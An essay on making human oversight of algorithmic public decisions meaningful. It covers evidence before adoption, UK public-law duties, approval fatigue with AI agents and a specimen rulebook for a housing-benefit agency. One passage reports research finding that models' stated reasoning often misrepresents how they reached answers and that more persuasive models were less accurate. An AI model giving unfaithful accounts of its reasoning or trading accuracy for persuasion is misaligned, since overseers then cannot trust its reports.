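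Organisations can also make a reviewer's formal power to overrule a system too risky to use. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The algorithm's supplier insists that the score does not replace a doctor's judgment, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Better training or a clearer display would not remove that risk.

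These examples come from fields where failure kills people and regulators can count the accidents, but failures to respect a claimant's dignity are much harder to count. Crootof and colleagues raised this problem about the EU's draft AI Act of 2021. They also objected that the draft divided duties between suppliers and users, leaving nobody responsible for the human-machine system as a whole. The final Act partly meets that objection by requiring the deployer to appoint and support competent overseers. But neither the bank nor its supplier has to show that the officers and the software make better decisions together than either would alone.

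### Evidence before adoption

Under Green's proposal, a government agency would need that evidence before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. Green calls this "institutional oversight" because it moves the main burden from the official who uses the algorithm to the people who chose it.

The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. Green would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software was. For other uses, the role of the algorithm would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm is one that tests have shown to be accurate and fair and that outsiders can inspect. People should decide alone if a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can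 rely mostly on software, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

An agency that wanted people and software to work together would then have to test them together. Green suggests starting with members of the public online, which is quick and cheap, then moving to a laboratory with the kind of staff the agency employs. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with Italian and German professionals was much like this laboratory stage, except that no agency's plans depended on the result. If staff could not do the checking the agency had planned for them, the agency could not adopt the system in that form. After adoption, it would record overrides, for example to see whether they differed by race.

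Finally, the agency would publish its case and wait for approval. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which since 2018 has required city departments to get the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. The council decides after a public report and meeting. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure they already use for new regulations: publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

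After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's procedure, the department would have had to publish the system's error rate beforehand, along with evidence that detectives could cope with it.

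### Cost, delay and capture

All this is expensive. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may not be justified when failures don't threaten lives, and that having a human in the loop may not be worth the effort of regulating the system properly. They would then consider other tools, such as audits, performance standards or a right to contest the result. Green limits the procedure to high-stakes uses, but a town that handles 300 claims a year could hardly afford its own experiments. Several towns could share an experiment, but the results might not apply to each of them, because Green also cites evidence that officials' responses to an algorithm depend on how their own office introduces it.

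Testing also takes time, and the agency keeps using its old method in the meantime. That method may be worse than the algorithm, as it was when Flint gave up its program for finding defective pipes. Green's procedure requires proof that the new algorithm works, although the existing process never had to pass a test. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still improve its work in other ways. A well-designed trial would also measure how officials perform without the software, so the agency would have evidence about both. If officials were clearly doing badly, the public body could approve a small trial on real cases with a fixed end date.

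Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is harder to deal with. Crootof and colleagues note that all three of their models involve industry and could suffer from capture, but they leave the problem aside. Boeing's conduct shows how much a regulator can depend on what a company tells it. Green relies on publicity and democratic approval, and points out that local campaigns have won bans on facial recognition despite resistance from agencies. But a city council may also rubber-stamp whatever the police chief recommends, especially if few members can judge a test report. It would help if an independent body ran the tests and published the data so that opponents could check the results.

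### The British duty to inquire

British public law already has duties that apply to an official decision whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. The best known is the duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. It is named after *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (reported in 1977). In 1976 the newly elected majority on Tameside council, near Manchester, dropped a plan to abolish selective schools, and the Education Secretary ordered the council to go ahead with it. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the order was unlawful.

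Suppose software flags a benefits claimant as probably having hidden some income. The official may have to check whether the software matched the right person, or ask the claimant whether a payment was a loan. The law firm Browne Jacobson applies this duty to inquire to the software's inputs too. A council that can't explain the source or quality of important data may struggle to defend its decision. Adding an official to the process or removing one doesn't free the agency from this duty.

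But the duty lets the public body decide how to inquire and how thoroughly. According to *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the necessary information. Facts that come to light after the decision don't count unless the decision-maker should have known them. An agency could probably defend relying on software for a routine check if it had tested the software carefully, but its position would be weaker if it had never asked about the error rate.

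Courts may expect a more thorough inquiry when the stakes are higher. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, describes a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a more onerous duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants. It is uncertain whether judges would treat automation bias as a failure to inquire. No court had applied the relevant principles to automation bias when *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* examined the possibility.

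Two other duties fill some of the gaps. An authority with discretion must not "fetter" it by giving up options the law has left open. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an official who could choose among several outcomes but whose employer only allows them to accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation. Public authorities must also have due regard to equality. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found a breach of that duty because the police had never tried to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not think it was enough that officers checked each match before acting on it.

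These duties don't bind a private bank or employer in the same way. The person affected usually has to go to court within three months, and a successful claimant often wins only a fresh decision, which may be the same as the old one.

### The Joint Committee's report

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, proposed duties that would reach further. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), sets out the committee's finding that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. The committee's principle is that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so.

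The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new AI Bill and a single regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and prior approval for other high-risk ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that developers as well as deployers would have due diligence duties. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose, but that regulation should be proportionate.

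The principle would sometimes be hard to apply. If a model misreads payslips, its developer is best placed to correct it. If reviewers get only ten seconds per case, only the agency can give them more time, and the developer may not know about the limit. Many wrongful decisions involve both faults, so a rule that applied only to the body best able to prevent the harm would leave one fault unaddressed.

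The committee still saw a role for human reviewers, but concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. An officer who sees only a summary written by the software would probably fail this test. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view.

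These are recommendations, and the government had two months to reply. Ministers could adopt the test for reviewers without a new Act, since Article 22D already allows them to make regulations on which kinds of case have "meaningful human involvement".

### When checking means doing the work again

Most of the rules so far suit software that produces a score, a match or a ranking. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also write the analysis that an official would otherwise write. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses the example of policing to argue that human review doesn't make sense for many of these tasks.

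With a narrow tool, the officer and the software do different jobs. Facial recognition finds a possible match and has a measured error rate. The officer doesn't have to compare the faces again, but adds information the software lacks, such as that the matched man was in prison that day. When a model summarises a long case file, the officer has no separate job. To find an error in the analysis, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out, and an officer who works it out saves no time by using the model.

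This argument is convincing for omissions but less so for stated facts. If the summary includes a claimant's house move on 4 May and cites page 212, anyone can check it in a minute. But an officer can discover that the summary leaves out a doctor's letter on page 87 only by reading the file. An agency could find out how often summaries leave out something important by having officers read the whole file in one case out of twenty, but this would not help the claimants in the other nineteen.

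The officer also cannot judge the analysis by the quality of the model's writing or explanations. Relins and Birks cite research in which models' stated reasoning often did not reflect what had produced their answers. They also cite a study with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Careful review is also hard to confine to "high-stakes" uses. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

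Relins and Birks want police forces to use a narrow tool wherever one is available, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed tests for particular policing tasks. A pause makes it harder to learn how officers use the models at work, but trials on closed cases could provide much of the evidence. Green's procedure could work similarly if the agency defined the task narrowly, because it can test "summaries of housing benefit files" but not "help with casework". The agency would also have to repeat the test when the supplier changed the model, because results for one version may not hold for the next.

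### Approving an agent's every step

An AI agent is software, usually built on a general-purpose model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching records, editing files and sending messages. Many agents ask the user to approve individual actions, which puts a human in the loop, but there can be a great many actions to approve.

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions on each benefit claim, the agency receives 500 claims a day, and officials must approve every action. They would get 30,000 requests a day. At ten seconds each, the requests would take 83 hours, or the full working day of more than ten officials. At a minute each, they would need more than 62 officials, who might process the claims faster by hand.

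In practice, people stop reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue" and cite research in which even experienced software developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. People who approve each step separately can also miss the danger in a sequence. Opening one claimant's file, copying a paragraph and writing to another claimant may each be harmless, but together these actions could disclose someone's medical history. Because developers often train models on people's responses, careless approvals may also make later agents worse.

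Mitchell and colleagues want developers to interrupt users at a few well-chosen points and design screens that help those who have lost track. Organisations should train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and preserve their skill at the underlying work. These measures should improve the approvals people give. But an agent can still act faster than anyone can read, so an agency also needs to reduce the number of approvals.

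Rules can set limits on a system in advance, a kind of control that Baum and Laux call anticipatory supervision. The firmest limits are technical. An agent without access to the payment system can't stop a payment, whatever its assessment of the claimant. Unlike a human approver, this limit works equally well at any hour. Limits can therefore replace approval for steps that are easy to reverse, and they can rule out some disasters entirely.

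Limits on what an agent may do don't ensure that it does those things correctly. An agent that is allowed to send letters could send 5,000 wrong ones, and a cap of 50 a day would only make the mistake smaller. Limits also cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw, but developers build agents to work out for themselves how to do a task. A claimant with an unusual reason for missing an appointment still needs someone who can recognise that reason.

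### A specification for a benefits agency

A law that put these ideas together would have to be much more specific than "a human must be in the loop". Imagine an agency that pays housing benefit. Each month its software flags 900 households as probably overpaid and recommends stopping their payments. An AI agent collects the documents and drafts a summary of each file. The agency might work under these rules:

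| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's role | To prevent wrongful stops. A named director, not the reviewer, answers for the software |
| Default | Payments continue until a reviewer stops them. Software may restart payments by itself |
| Information | The reviewer reads the original documents and records a view before seeing the summary or the recommendation |
| Powers | The reviewer can question the claimant, request records, reduce a payment instead of stopping it, and overrule the software without a supervisor's signature |
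| Time | An average of at least 45 minutes per file |
| Limits on the agent | It can read files and draft summaries, but can't send letters or reach the payment system |

Before adopting the software, the agency would have its own officials decide several hundred closed cases, some with the software and some without. The agency could adopt it only if it led to fewer wrongful stops than the current method and an elected body approved it after seeing the results.

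A household whose payments stop may lose its home, so the default is for the agency to keep paying if the software fails or the reviewers are ill. The agency accepts that it may have to recover some of the money later.

If reviewers received only flagged files, they would know the recommendation before opening them, so the agency adds 100 randomly chosen unflagged files a month and does not mark them as unflagged. At 45 minutes each, the 1,000 files take 750 hours, which requires six reviewers if each has 125 hours a month for casework. If the queue grows, the agency has to hire more reviewers or flag fewer households, because it is not allowed to shorten the reviews.

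The power to question the claimant helps the agency meet its duty to inquire, and the option of a smaller reduction keeps it from fettering its discretion. The reviewer also records the reasons for each stop. Claimants are entitled to a written explanation of decisions they can appeal, as the barristers' magazine Counsel explains. An agency that can't say how it reached a decision will also find it hard to show that it considered equality.

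To measure the results, a second team decides some cases again from the original documents, without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. Each quarter an outside auditor picks 300 flagged cases in which a reviewer stopped the payments and 100 in which a reviewer overruled the software. At two hours per case, this takes 800 hours, the work of slightly more than two full-time staff. The auditor publishes the results, along with the time spent per file, the outcomes of appeals, and any differences by race, sex or disability.

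Suppose reviewers stopped 2,100 payments in a quarter and overruled the software 600 times. The second team finds that 2% of the stops in its sample were wrong and half the overrules were right. Across all the cases, that suggests 42 wrongful stops and 300 overpayments that reviewers allowed to continue. Without review, there would have been 342 wrongful stops. The reviewers therefore prevented 300 wrongful stops, which was their role. Accuracy alone would not show this benefit, because the total number of errors is 342 with or without review.

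The agency must suspend the software if the second team finds 15 or more wrongful stops (5%) in its sample of 300. If the true rate were 2%, chance would trigger a suspension only about once in 800 quarters. If it were 8%, the software would be suspended about 98% of the time. If it were exactly 5%, the software would be suspended slightly more than half the time. A larger sample would take more staff hours.

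During a suspension, the software flags nobody, and officials choose cases by the previous method. They re-examine every payment stopped that quarter, because the sample identifies only some of the households that lost money by mistake. The director can't restart the software until it passes the original test again. At an error rate of 5%, about 105 households would wrongly lose their housing benefit in a quarter with 2,100 stops. The elected body that approves the software should therefore set the limit on that rate, not the agency or its supplier.
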